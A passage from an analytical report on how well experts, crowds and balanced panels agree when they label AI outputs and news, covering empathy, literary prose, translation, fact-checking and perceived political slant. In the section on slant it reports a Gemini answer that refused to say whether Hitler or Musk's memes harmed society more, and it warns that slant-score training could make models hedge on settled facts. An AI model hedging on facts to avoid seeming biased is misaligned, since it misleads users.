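Across all eight qualities, the psychiatrists' ICC was 0.27 for a single rater, which gives 0.53 for the average of three raters, 0.79 for ten and 0.92 for thirty. For boundaries, even the average of thirty raters would reach only 0.74. These figures assume that new raters would differ from one another about as much as A, B and C did.

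An average rating is reliable if another panel recruited in the same way would reproduce it, but it may not reflect a view that anyone holds. If half of all psychiatrists would rate an answer 5 and the other half would rate it 2, a panel of a thousand will reliably average about 3.5.

But a larger panel could show how common each outlook is. Researchers could sort perhaps 60 psychiatrists by outlook before showing them any answers, then check whether those who share an outlook give more similar scores. If they don't, the differences are probably personal. Recruiting more American psychiatrists still wouldn't show how patients or clinicians elsewhere would rate the same answers.

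### Whether experts can state their criteria

Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to declare their clinical outlook before they start rating, and keeping the scores from each outlook separate. This works only if experts can describe how they judge and then stick to it.

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied both conditions in a very different field. Their nine experts, three in language technology and six from the IT industry, scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. The experts later described their backgrounds and explained how they assigned scores. Lin's team then used model editing to imitate each expert by making small, targeted changes to a language model.

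The model imitated seven of the nine experts less accurately when the researchers gave it the experts' stated criteria as well as their backgrounds. On average, it matched an expert's exact score 29% of the time with the background alone and 26% with the criteria added. The criteria should have improved the imitations if they captured how the experts judged.

Lin and colleagues suggest that much of the experts' judgment is tacit, meaning they can't fully put it into words. But they tested only one editing method on one fairly small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which may have made poor use of the extra text. The experts also described their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have been rationalizing. A fairer test would give one expert's written criteria to another expert and see whether the two experts' scores moved closer together.

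When the experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, though the rest moved by one point. The researchers don't say how many scores they collected again, but the reported shares are all exact eighths, so there may have been as few as eight.

The psychiatrists rated each answer only once, so nobody knows how much of their disagreement comes from this kind of drift. Drift is unlikely to explain C's scores for boundaries, which hardly varied.

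### Experts and the crowd on empathy

Experts have agreed much more about empathy in ordinary text conversations. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, studied 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to be supportive. They compared ratings from three experts, three language models and crowdworkers on 21 questions from four rating schemes.

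The experts were three of the study's authors: two senior communications professors and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. "The crowd" was a convenience sample from Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Prolific. Between one and eleven crowdworkers rated each conversation, and the researchers averaged the scores.

The median weighted kappa, which counts larger disagreements more heavily, was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.33 between the experts' median rating and the crowd's average. The experts agreed with one another more than with the crowd on 17 of the 21 questions, including most of those below.

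| What raters judged about the reply | Kappa between experts | Kappa between experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Gives practical advice | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Explores the person's feelings | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Shifts the focus to the supporter | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Would make the person feel validated | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Expresses warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Dismisses the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.12 |
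| Communicates understanding | 0.29 | 0.37 |

In one conversation, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone has. One of four crowdworkers agreed. The other three thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more, or showed understanding.

The kappas don't show how well crowdworkers agreed with one another. The crowdworkers may have shared a more generous standard, since they gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. They may also have been able to recognize empathy. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) later found that lay participants reliably judged replies that met the experts' criteria to be more empathic.

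The language models did nearly as well as the experts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a median kappa of 0.60 with the experts' ratings. But its instructions included a guide to empathic communication and three examples with expert scores, while most of the crowdworkers had little or no training. It also did badly on dismissive replies, with a kappa of 0.17, so a developer who relied on it could miss some of the most hurtful replies.

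### Why the two groups of experts differed

Both studies asked about empathy, but the psychiatrists' ICC for it was 0.204, while the communications experts' kappa on the most similar question was 0.53. The formulas don't explain the gap, because this form of kappa usually gives nearly the same result as the psychiatrists' ICC. Subject matter alone doesn't explain it either, because the conversations the communications experts rated ranged from workplace setbacks to self-harm, according to Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026).

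One likely reason is that the communications experts judged replies that varied more in quality. Ordinary people wrote those replies, and some were clumsy. For three of the four sources of conversations, the researchers deliberately included replies that earlier crowdworkers had rated very high or very low. The psychiatrists judged chatbot answers that were nearly all polished and polite.

Agreement also depends on the form of the question. The communications experts agreed most on visible features, such as whether a reply contained advice or questions, and less on whether it communicated understanding. The psychiatrists had to combine warmth, validation, respect and lack of bias into a single score for empathy. To judge harm, they had to imagine what an unknown reader would do next.

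The communications experts may also have agreed more because they shared more theory. Their field has well-developed ideas about supportive communication, while psychiatrists learn several kinds of therapy and treat different patients. Training together doesn't seem to be the main reason, because only two of the three communications experts had done so and the median kappa was similar for all three pairs, between 0.54 and 0.60.

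Experts can agree with one another and still be wrong about how a reply feels to the person who receives it. If a label is supposed to record whether someone felt understood, that person's own answer is the standard. For six questions, the people seeking support also rated the replies they received, reporting how understood or cared for they felt. The crowd's ratings were closer to theirs than the three experts' were, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Kumar and colleagues point out that the crowd and the support seekers both gave generous scores, which could explain some of the match. Checking which raters best predicted how the support seekers ranked the replies would remove that effect.

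## Literary prose and translation judged by trained and general readers

No single reader can settle whether a piece of literary prose is good. In a blind comparison, writers from creative-writing programs mostly preferred passages written by people to passages written by AI models, while college-educated general readers slightly preferred the AI passages. After the researchers trained an AI model on particular authors' books, both groups preferred its passages to those written by people.

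The writers' labels were much more consistent than the general readers', but the study doesn't show that they were more correct. Expertise is easier to test in translation, because a rater can check a translation against the original. Professional translators noticed differences that crowdworkers missed.

### Twenty-eight writers and 516 general readers

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers, nearly all students or graduates of leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in creative writing. The writers produced passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Kazuo Ishiguro. Three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, got the same instructions as the writers, which consisted of 20 sample passages, a description of the author's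 style, and a detailed account of what the new passage should contain. This produced 150 pairs, each with one human and one AI passage.

The same 28 writers served as the trained readers, though none judged their own work. The general readers were 516 Prolific workers with college degrees, born and living in the United States or Britain. They were a convenience sample and weren't required to be fiction readers, though Chakrabarty and colleagues describe them as broadly representative of people who buy books.

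Three trained readers and 19 general readers judged each pair without knowing who or what had written the passages. In one task, they chose the better-written passage. In another, they also saw the original author's version and chose the passage closer to it in style.

The researchers report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If readers choose the AI passage in 30 of 100 comparisons, the odds of choosing it are 30/70, or 0.43, and the odds of choosing the human passage are 70/30, or 2.33. Dividing 0.43 by 2.33 gives an odds ratio of 0.18. A ratio of 1 means readers had no preference, and a ratio below 1 means they preferred the human passages.

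This kind of ratio makes preferences look stronger than they are. Readers who reject one passage choose the other, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds (0.43 × 0.43 = 0.18). The readers in the example chose the human passage only 2.3 times as often, but a ratio of 0.18 could suggest a preference of more than five to one.

For writing quality, trained readers chose the AI passage 27% of the time and general readers 57%. The odds ratios were 0.13 and 1.82, respectively. Chakrabarty and colleagues call the trained readers' results a six- to eight-fold preference for human text, but these readers chose the human passage less than three times as often as the AI one.

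The trained readers also distinguished more sharply between the models. They chose passages by GPT-4o and Gemini 19% of the time and Claude's 43% of the time, though chance could explain why Claude's figure was below 50%. General readers chose GPT-4o's passages 62% of the time, Claude's 60% and Gemini's 50%. A developer deciding between GPT-4o and Claude would have seen a clear preference for Claude among the trained readers but a near tie among the general readers.

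### Consistent readers and large panels

Trained readers agreed moderately about quality, with a kappa of 0.41, while general readers' kappa was 0.08. By a rough calculation, two trained readers chose the same passage about three-quarters of the time, and two general readers about 55% of the time, barely more than chance.

The general readers' low agreement could reflect varied tastes or skimming. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but most adults would need over three minutes to read two 450-word passages. They also required a written explanation of each choice, which should have caught some careless readers. Random choices would pull the results toward 50%, so they can't explain why general readers leaned toward the AI passages.

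A large panel can make up for low agreement among its members. If kappa is used in place of the intraclass correlation, the formula for the reliability of an average gives about 0.62 for 19 general readers and 0.68 for three trained ones. The costs may also be similar. The trained readers earned $7.50 per quality comparison, or $22.50 for three readers. The general readers earned $15 an hour, so 19 of them would cost about $24 if each comparison took five minutes. A developer could therefore get similarly repeatable labels from either group at about the same price, and would have to choose between them based on whose taste to follow.

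### After training on an author's books

Chakrabarty and colleagues next fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors, making a separate model for each. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained the model to write the passage from the description. They left out the passages the writers had imitated. Each fine-tuned model wrote one passage, which readers compared with three written by humans.

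| What readers judged | AI passages | Trained readers: odds ratio | Trained readers: chose AI | General readers: odds ratio | General readers: chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing quality | Prompted only | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Writing quality | Fine-tuned | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Closeness to the author's style | Prompted only | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Closeness to the author's style | Fine-tuned | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

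The gap between the groups narrowed from 30 percentage points to 12 on quality and from 22 to 6 on style. The remaining gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, especially the one on quality.

The fine-tuned model received 93% of all quality votes when the passages imitated Cheryl Strayed, but 49% when they imitated Kazuo Ishiguro. General readers cast 63 of the 72 votes in each case, so these figures mostly reflect their taste. Writers were paid $75 for each human imitation, so the results don't show that readers would prefer the AI to Strayed or Ishiguro themselves.

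A companion study by Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, counts majority votes instead of individual choices. It isn't an independent replication because it covers the same experiment, with 131 general readers. A majority of trained readers preferred the human passage for quality in 82.7% of pairs, while a majority of general readers did so in 44.0%. After fine-tuning, a majority of trained readers preferred the AI passage in 62.2% of pairs, and a majority of general readers did so in 68.9%.

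Majority voting makes a preference look more lopsided. Trained readers chose the human text in 73% of their individual judgments, but a panel of three favored it in almost 83% of pairs. In the companion study, the groups differed by only six pairs out of 90 after fine-tuning. This difference was not statistically significant, but a sample of 90 pairs could easily miss a real gap of ten points. The larger study, with 516 general readers, is better evidence that the groups still differed.

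### How much clichés explain

The trained readers objected to clichés, among other things. When imitating the novelist Ottessa Moshfegh, Gemini wrote of "a haunting reminder of the fragility of life" and "a gaping hole in my soul". The fine-tuned model's narrator goes from the bodega to Circuit City and charges a television to her Visa card.

To measure clichés, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.1 list possible ones in each passage, and two researchers checked the lists. They counted only phrases that both accepted, then divided the number of words in those phrases by the length of the passage. They also ran the passages through Pangram, a program that estimates whether an AI model wrote a text. Pangram flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models as AI-written, but only one of the 30 from fine-tuned models.

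Trained readers tended to reject passages with high Pangram scores, but general readers didn't. Clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between those scores and the trained readers' choices. After fine-tuning, the figure was 1.3%, too small to distinguish from zero.

So clichés explain part of the link, but most of it has some other explanation. The fall to 1.3% adds little evidence, because almost every passage in the fine-tuned comparison had a low Pangram score, which left hardly any link to explain. Prompted AI passages also differ from human ones in many ways besides clichés. To test more directly how much clichés mattered, an editor could remove only the clichés from the AI passages and show the results to new trained readers.

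### Expertise or professional taste

The two groups gave different reasons for their choices. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers praised writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. Trained readers discussed the narrator's voice, specific images and over-explanation, and often pointed to the same phrases as each other. Their explanations averaged 126 words, compared with 79 for general readers.

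This apparent effect of expertise may partly reflect the instructions. Readers were told to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness, with fluency defined as "natural and smooth writing", so general readers who chose the smoother passage were following the instructions. A trained reader who preferred a strange but memorable voice was applying a standard learned elsewhere, though it could arguably count as effectiveness.

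One general reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long". That is a good reason not to enjoy the passage, but it doesn't show that the imitation is bad, since Wallace was known for very long sentences.

The trained readers' agreement may come partly from a shared education. They were aged 25 to 35, and almost all came from American MFA programs. In an interview after the experiment, one said AI's homogenizing voice was "not different from the homogenizing impulse of American MFA programs". The trained readers had also written all the human passages. A reader who favored the habits taught in these programs would tend to prefer a colleague's work to a chatbot's, even if they never judged their own.

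The trained readers may also have recognized AI writing and marked it down for that reason. Several said they were good at spotting it, and one told the interviewer that "you want to always be picking the person". If so, their later preference for the fine-tuned passages doesn't prove they were impartial, because they may have failed to recognize those passages as AI writing. The researchers could have checked by asking readers, after each choice, which passage they thought an AI had written.

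The style task gives better evidence of a skill, because the readers had an original to compare with. Trained readers agreed more about style (kappa 0.58) than about quality when the AI was only prompted, while general readers split almost evenly between the human and AI imitations. But there is no independent record of which imitations were closer to the original. A future study could include a second, little-known passage by the same author and see which group more often picked it over an imitation. Editors and critics from outside the MFA programs could also judge the existing pairs. If they agreed with the MFA writers, the preference would be harder to dismiss as a taste particular to their programs.

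Whose labels are right depends on what the developer wants. These writers, several of whom have since won fellowships, signed publishing contracts or become magazine editors, would be good judges for a writing tool for literary magazines. Parents and children are better judges for a chatbot that writes bedtime stories. Coyne thinks the choice between such styles is largely up to the designers.

### What a model would learn from each group

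Neither study trained a model on the readers' choices, but the ideal formula for preference training gives a rough idea of the effect. If β were 0.1 and a model initially wrote half of its passages in the style of the prompted AI and half in the style of the MFA writers, training on the general readers' 57% preference would raise the share in the AI style to about 95%. Training on the trained readers' labels would nearly eliminate that style.

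The result depends heavily on how a developer weights the two groups. If each group gets equal weight, 42% of the combined vote goes to the AI passages, and the ideal model would write in the AI style about 4% of the time. If each reader gets one vote, at the study's ratio of 19 general readers to three trained ones, 53% of the vote goes to the AI passages, and the ideal model would use the AI style about 79% of the time. Neither weighting gives a balanced model, so a developer who wants to serve both audiences would do better to train separate styles and let users choose.

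A reward model trained on general readers' preferences would probably learn to reward clear, smooth prose and simple emotional appeal. One trained on the MFA writers' preferences would learn to penalize stock phrases and explanations of what the characters' actions already show, and it might also learn to reward whatever is fashionable in MFA programs. Developers have trained many chatbots on the preferences of people without literary training, which may partly explain how the chatbots write, although this experiment didn't test that.

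### Marking errors in translation

Translators have an agreed list of errors to look for, unlike readers of literary prose. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) used such a list in *Experts, Errors, and Context* to recheck results from the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), an annual event where research teams compete to build the best translation system.

In 2018, a research team used ratings from bilingual crowdworkers and found no significant difference between its system's translations and a professional's. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) questioned whether crowdworkers could still judge systems this good, and whether raters could catch mistakes that only show up across several sentences.

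Freitag and colleagues hired professional translators, all native speakers of the language they were translating into, and let them read whole documents. For each language pair, six translators highlighted every error and labeled its type and severity. Each error added points to a sentence's score, so lower scores were better. A major error, such as a mistranslation, added five points, and most minor errors added one. Minor punctuation errors added 0.1, and a garbled passage added 25. A sentence with one major mistranslation and two awkward phrases would score 7.

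Another six professionals and a group of crowdworkers rated the same translations on a scale from 0 to 6. There were 276 crowdworkers for English to German and 70 for Chinese to English. The table shows how each group ranked some of the translations. Each ranking covers ten translations, except WMT's own ranking for Chinese to English, which covers nine.

| Translation | WMT's own raters | Crowdworkers, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals marking errors |
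|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German: first human translation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English to German: second human translation | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| English to German: human paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| English to German: professionals' top machine | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Chinese to English: first human translation | Not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese to English: second human translation | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
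| Chinese to English: professionals' top machine | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. The two groups used different methods and shared no members, so their agreement suggests that the choice of raters affected the rankings more than error marking did. However, error marking showed a wider gap between human and machine translations and helped separate systems of similar quality.

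The fairest comparison is between the crowdworkers and the professionals who used the same scale. WMT's Chinese-to-English raters were also crowdworkers, but they compared each translation with another English translation instead of the Chinese original, so their ranking partly reflects a different task. On the shared scale, the crowdworkers' average scores for the ten English translations fell within 0.28 points of one another. Some of their ranking may therefore be due to chance, particularly as they rated each segment once and the professionals rated it three times.

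The German paraphrase was a translation that linguists had reworded as freely as they could. Freitag and colleagues conclude from its low rankings that crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. That explanation fits the crowdworkers' ranking of fifth, but not the last place it got from WMT's raters for German, who were researchers and translators. Some people with relevant experience evidently disliked it too, or judged it too quickly.

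The professionals' advantage was mostly in judging accuracy. Mistranslation caused most of the major errors, and counting only accuracy errors gave almost the same ranking as counting all errors. The professionals were less uniform about style than about accuracy. One of the six German raters hardly ever marked a phrase as awkward, while another used that label more than most.

Freitag and colleagues tried several penalties for major errors and chose five points because that penalty gave stable rankings that still separated the systems. They didn't measure which errors readers minded most. A reader might forgive five awkward phrases more easily than one wrong date, or might stop reading because of the awkward phrases.

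### Translation contests in 2025 and 2026

Marking errors has since become standard, usually in a simpler form. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) names two methods as the accepted standards at WMT, the one Freitag and colleagues used and Error Span Annotation. In Error Span Annotation, raters mark errors as major or minor without labeling their type, then give an overall score from 0 to 100. WMT used this simpler method in 2025, typically for 18 systems per language pair, according to *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025). Systems not selected for human evaluation got only an automatic ranking.

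For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have people judge almost every system and to show them several translations at once. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, had tested this layout on English-to-Japanese translations with professional translators, whom they describe as similar to WMT's raters. Showing three translations together instead of one cut the average time per passage from 78 seconds to 54 and the average difference between two raters' scores from 20 points to 17. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that 383 raters marked 561,481 errors in the output of 48 systems in the 2026 contest.

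Professionals no longer always put human translations first. When translators in a study by Zouhar and colleagues saw three versions at a time, they gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro an average of 83.2 and the human translation 81.3. The test covered one language pair and only 97 passages, so the order could change with other texts. But the large lead that professionals gave human translators in 2021 was over the machine translation systems of 2020. Similarly, the MFA writers preferred human prose only until the researchers fine-tuned the model.

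*Beyond Prompts* introduces an AI evaluator that finds translation errors as well as experts do, at about a twentieth of the cost. Experts still had to mark errors in English-to-Russian translations to provide the labels it was tested against.

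## Disputed facts and political slant judged by balanced crowds

People who judge political claims often disagree about which sources to trust, whereas translators can check a translation against the original. Many questions also mix facts with politics. Whether a voter ID law reduced turnout is a factual question, but whether a state should require voter ID is a political one. Fact-checkers are trained to answer the factual question, which voters may get wrong, but voters have as good a claim as anyone to settle the political one.

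One remedy is to balance the crowd politically, or to count only support from both sides. Balanced crowds have come close to professional fact-checkers on older news and matched them when raters searched for evidence first, but they did worse in a study of fresh news. They can also judge how slanted an AI answer seems, though that doesn't show whether the answer is accurate. The three studies that compared crowds with fact-checkers tested judgments of news articles, not AI outputs.

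### Headlines judged in half a minute

For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Allen, Arechar and colleagues started with articles that Facebook's software had picked out, mostly because they seemed likely to be false, were spreading widely, or concerned health or civic life. The researchers kept those with a factual claim in the headline or first sentence and chose 207 at random. Facebook's software classed 109 of the 207 as political.

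"The public" was a convenience sample of 1,128 Americans from Mechanical Turk. Their average age was 35, and two-thirds had a bachelor's degree. Each person read the headlines and first sentences of 20 articles, usually spending less than half a minute on each. The experts were three freelance fact-checkers, who read every article in full and researched it online. Both groups scored the articles on seven scales, such as accuracy and objectivity, and the researchers averaged the seven scores. They formed balanced crowds by drawing equal numbers of people who preferred the Democratic Party and people who preferred the Republican Party.

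The three fact-checkers often disagreed, and all chose the same label (true, misleading, false or unsure) for only 49% of the articles. The average correlation between two fact-checkers' scores was 0.62 overall and 0.56 for political articles. The scores of a 22-person crowd that also saw the publisher's name had a correlation of 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average, so Allen and colleagues concluded that a small balanced crowd can match professionals.

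That comparison favors the crowd, because an average of three people is easier to predict than one person. If the fact-checkers' scores correlate at 0.62 with one another, a crowd that correlates at 0.66 with their average should correlate at only about 0.57 with any one of them. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, found the same problem and point to an appendix where Allen's team used a single fact-checker as the target for both groups. The crowd did slightly worse than another fact-checker. That is still a good result for people who had read two sentences, and ten raters cost only about 90 cents per article.

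Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, but an all-Democratic crowd did not agree with them significantly more than a balanced one. Balancing the crowd therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, as measured against the fact-checkers, and it makes accusations of bias harder to sustain. Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of Republicans considered fact-checkers biased.

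Balance removes partisan error only when the two sides err by equal amounts in opposite directions:

average of a balanced crowd = truth + (Democrats' average error + Republicans' average error) / 2

Averaging the ratings of a politically balanced crowd cancels the two sides' errors only if those errors are equal and opposite. If one side scores a false article two points too high and the other scores it one point too low, the average is still half a point too high. If both parties believe the same myth, balance doesn't help. Allen and colleagues also warn that their method suits a country with two parties of similar size. Elsewhere, a majority could certify falsehoods about a small minority.

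### Stories less than three days old

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, asked people to judge 135 popular articles within 72 hours of publication, often before any fact-checking organization had covered them. Each day, the researchers took the most popular article from each of three groups of low-quality news sites: left-leaning, right-leaning and neither. Each full article went to about 90 American adults, recruited through a survey firm, and to professional fact-checkers, whose most common verdict decided whether the article counted as false.

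In the team's main results, reported in Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox* (2021), a single fact-checker matched the most common verdict of the others 72.8% of the time. With simple voting rules, random and ideologically balanced crowds stayed below 63%, and crowds of people with high political knowledge reached 64%. Two machine-learning methods for combining the ratings reached 68%, close to the professionals' 69.4% on the same articles. But these were the best of several methods, so their scores may be partly due to luck.

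Godel's team suggests that the choice of articles may explain much of the difference from Allen's results. All of the team's articles came from sites known for false stories, while Facebook's list included mainstream news, which ordinary people judge better. Timing may also have contributed, because many of Facebook's articles were months or years old and the truth about them was well established. Allen's crowd also read less, seeing only the headline and first sentence.

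Chance may also have contributed to the gap between the crowds and the professionals. Resnick and colleagues calculate that with 135 articles, an accuracy figure can easily be off by eight points, which is nearly the whole gap.

### Searching for evidence before rating

Resnick and colleagues tested some of these explanations by collecting new ratings of 368 articles from the two projects. Four experienced journalists rated them all. Mechanical Turk workers in the United States again stood in for the public. They had to pass a quiz on the instructions and answer at least two of four political knowledge questions. For each article, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives gave ratings under each of three sets of instructions.

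The researchers measured how well a panel's average predicted the score of a journalist who wasn't on the panel. They applied the same test to panels of journalists, which makes the comparison fairer than in the earlier studies. The table shows how many lay raters it took to match one, two or three journalists.

| What lay raters did before rating | To match one journalist | To match two | To match three | Correlation between liberals' and conservatives' averages |
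|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the article | 8 | More than 54 | More than 54 | 0.82 |
| Also searched for evidence | 4 | 8 | 16 | 0.88 |
| Also reviewed links that other raters had found | 4 | 14 | More than 54 | 0.90 |

Searching made lay panels much better and brought liberals and conservatives closer together. Reviewing other people's links brought the two groups closer still, but large panels gained less from it. The smaller gain fits the jury theorem, because raters who look at the same links probably make some of the same mistakes.

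Each rating cost a dollar, so 16 searchers cost $16 per article. Some of the benefit of searching may come from who was willing to do it, since only 28% of those assigned to search passed the qualification stage, compared with 41% of those who only had to open the article. Facebook paid for the study and stood to gain from a cheap substitute for fact-checkers.

The new ratings included 98 of the low-quality articles that Godel's team had analyzed. On these, 19 or more lay raters did better than three journalists, so poor sources alone don't make a crowd fail. Timing is a likelier explanation for the different results, because the new raters saw the articles weeks or months after publication, when a search could turn up corrections. But they had also passed a knowledge test, so the comparison doesn't isolate timing. A study could do that by randomly splitting one pool of raters in half and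 giving both halves the same instructions, with one half rating each article on its second day and the other half three months later.

Political articles remained harder. On the 109 from Facebook's list, even 54 lay raters could not match three journalists. Liberals agreed with the journalists more than conservatives did. Among raters who searched, about two liberals did as well as one journalist, but it took five or six conservatives. Resnick and colleagues say they can't tell whether the liberals knew more or shared a bias with the journalists. Whichever explanation is right, a developer who selects lay raters by their agreement with journalists would end up with a more liberal pool.

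Chatbot answers might be harder to rate than these articles because they usually come without a publisher's name. The missing name may make little difference, since showing the publisher to Allen's crowd raised its correlation with the fact-checkers by only 0.03 to 0.06. Fluent wording may matter more, because dubious websites often look unreliable, while a chatbot writes false statements in the same style as true ones.

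### Perceived slant in AI answers

Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked people to judge AI outputs for slant instead of accuracy. They put 30 political questions, on topics including school vouchers, transgender rights and birthright citizenship, to 24 language models from eight companies (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). 10,007 Americans then made 180,126 evaluations, comparing answers head to head without knowing which model had written them (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). Hall describes the respondents as a representative sample in his essay *AI's Political Architecture*.

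For 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant and saw it in all eight companies' models, while Democrats saw a slant in those of seven. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted and Google's the least, with about a fourfold difference between them.

A repeat survey in late summer 2025 covered newer models. This time respondents rated Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, as the most left-leaning, and they saw a noticeable left slant in every major model except Google's Gemini. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five major models. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the rankings are out of date, but the two parties' partial agreement about slant is still informative.

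A simple model shows why. Suppose that readers judge slant by comparing an answer with their own idea of the middle:

perceived slant = position of the answer − position that the reader considers neutral

On a scale where negative numbers are left-wing and positive numbers are right-wing, Democrats might place the middle at −2 and Republicans at +2. An answer at 0 would then seem two points too far right to Democrats and two points too far left to Republicans. An answer at −3 would seem too far left to both parties, by one point for Democrats and five for Republicans. The survey's main result resembles this second pattern. If only Republicans had seen a left slant, their own position could have explained it. Because many Democrats saw one too, the answers were probably to the left of what either party considers neutral.

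### Slant and accuracy

That formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is true. Perceived slant can change when the readers change, even if the answer stays the same. If a chatbot correctly says that Joe Biden won the 2020 election, people who believe that Donald Trump won may call the answer slanted. A developer may want to know about that reaction, but it isn't evidence that the answer is wrong.

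The survey's questions were mostly about values, so accuracy was seldom the issue. One question was whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered yes, on the grounds that the penalty gives people no second chance. The answer didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and respondents rated it as left-leaning. Readers can notice that kind of omission even when nothing in the answer is false.

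When told to be neutral, the models gave answers that respondents found less slanted, better and more trustworthy. The neutral answers used more words such as "complex" and "balance". Such wording suits a contested question like the death penalty, but a model trained to earn low slant scores on every question might also hedge about settled facts. Hall gives an example from February 2024, when someone asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and it replied that each person should decide.

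In Coyne's terms, a balanced panel supplies good evidence about how a community perceives an answer, but the facts need a separate check. A developer also needs to test an AI judge before replacing the panel with it, because Hall found that language models' ratings of slant often differed from those of Americans.

### Requiring support from both sides

Community Notes, a program on the social network X, goes further than averaging a balanced crowd. Volunteers write short corrections to posts, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) recount in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* that X, then called Twitter, replaced a simple majority rule in March 2022 with one that requires support from people with different points of view.

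X doesn't ask raters about their politics. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, explain that it infers each person's viewpoint from how that person has rated other notes. Two people who have rated many of the same notes and nearly always disagreed will end up far apart. In simplified form, the algorithm then splits the support for each note into two parts:

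chance of a "helpful" rating = shared support + rater's viewpoint × divisiveness of the note

In this invented example, 80 raters hold viewpoint P, which counts as +1, and 20 hold viewpoint Q, which counts as −1.

| Note | "Helpful" among P | "Helpful" among Q | "Helpful" among all 100 | Shared support | Divisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 25% | 81% | 60% | 35 points |
| Second | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 |

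Under majority rule, X would publish both notes, and the first would look stronger. If the new rule required 65% shared support, X would publish only the second. In this simple case, shared support equals the support from a panel of half P and half Q, so the rule imitates a balanced crowd even when most volunteers are on one side.

Cross-party support does not reliably show whether a note is true. The first note might accurately correct an election rumor that Q's supporters want to believe, and the rule would then suppress it. The rule would also approve a false note that both sides accept.

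### Missing and late notes

Razuvayevskaya and colleagues analyzed more than 1.8 million notes and found that only 11.5% reached the agreement needed for publication. Published notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the post, though some very slow notes may raise that average. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before someone wrote the first note and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict. A delay of about 18 hours is long for a post that spreads mostly on its first day.

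Notes can fail because too few people rate them, as well as because the two sides disagree. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, the effective minimum for publication. Many of these might have won support from both sides if more people had looked at them.

The volunteers aren't a representative sample either. They need an X account that is at least six months old, and they choose what to write about and rate. The most active 10% of writers produced 58% of the notes.

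Important claims can therefore go uncorrected. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found that X's Community Notes program had failed to flag 93.1% of false election claims, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, replaced its American fact-checking partners in 2025 with Community Notes, a program similar to X's. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that only 3.0% of the Instagram posts fact-checked by the news agency AFP since April 2025 carried a note, compared with 20.5% of such posts on X. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did under the old program.

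Both figures can be right, because volunteers and professionals choose different posts. A comparison that starts from AFP's list will always make AFP's coverage look complete. A fuller comparison would also start from posts with notes and count how many AFP had checked. But if volunteers mostly correct harmless mistakes, their larger number of notes does little to make up for the notes missing from posts AFP checked.

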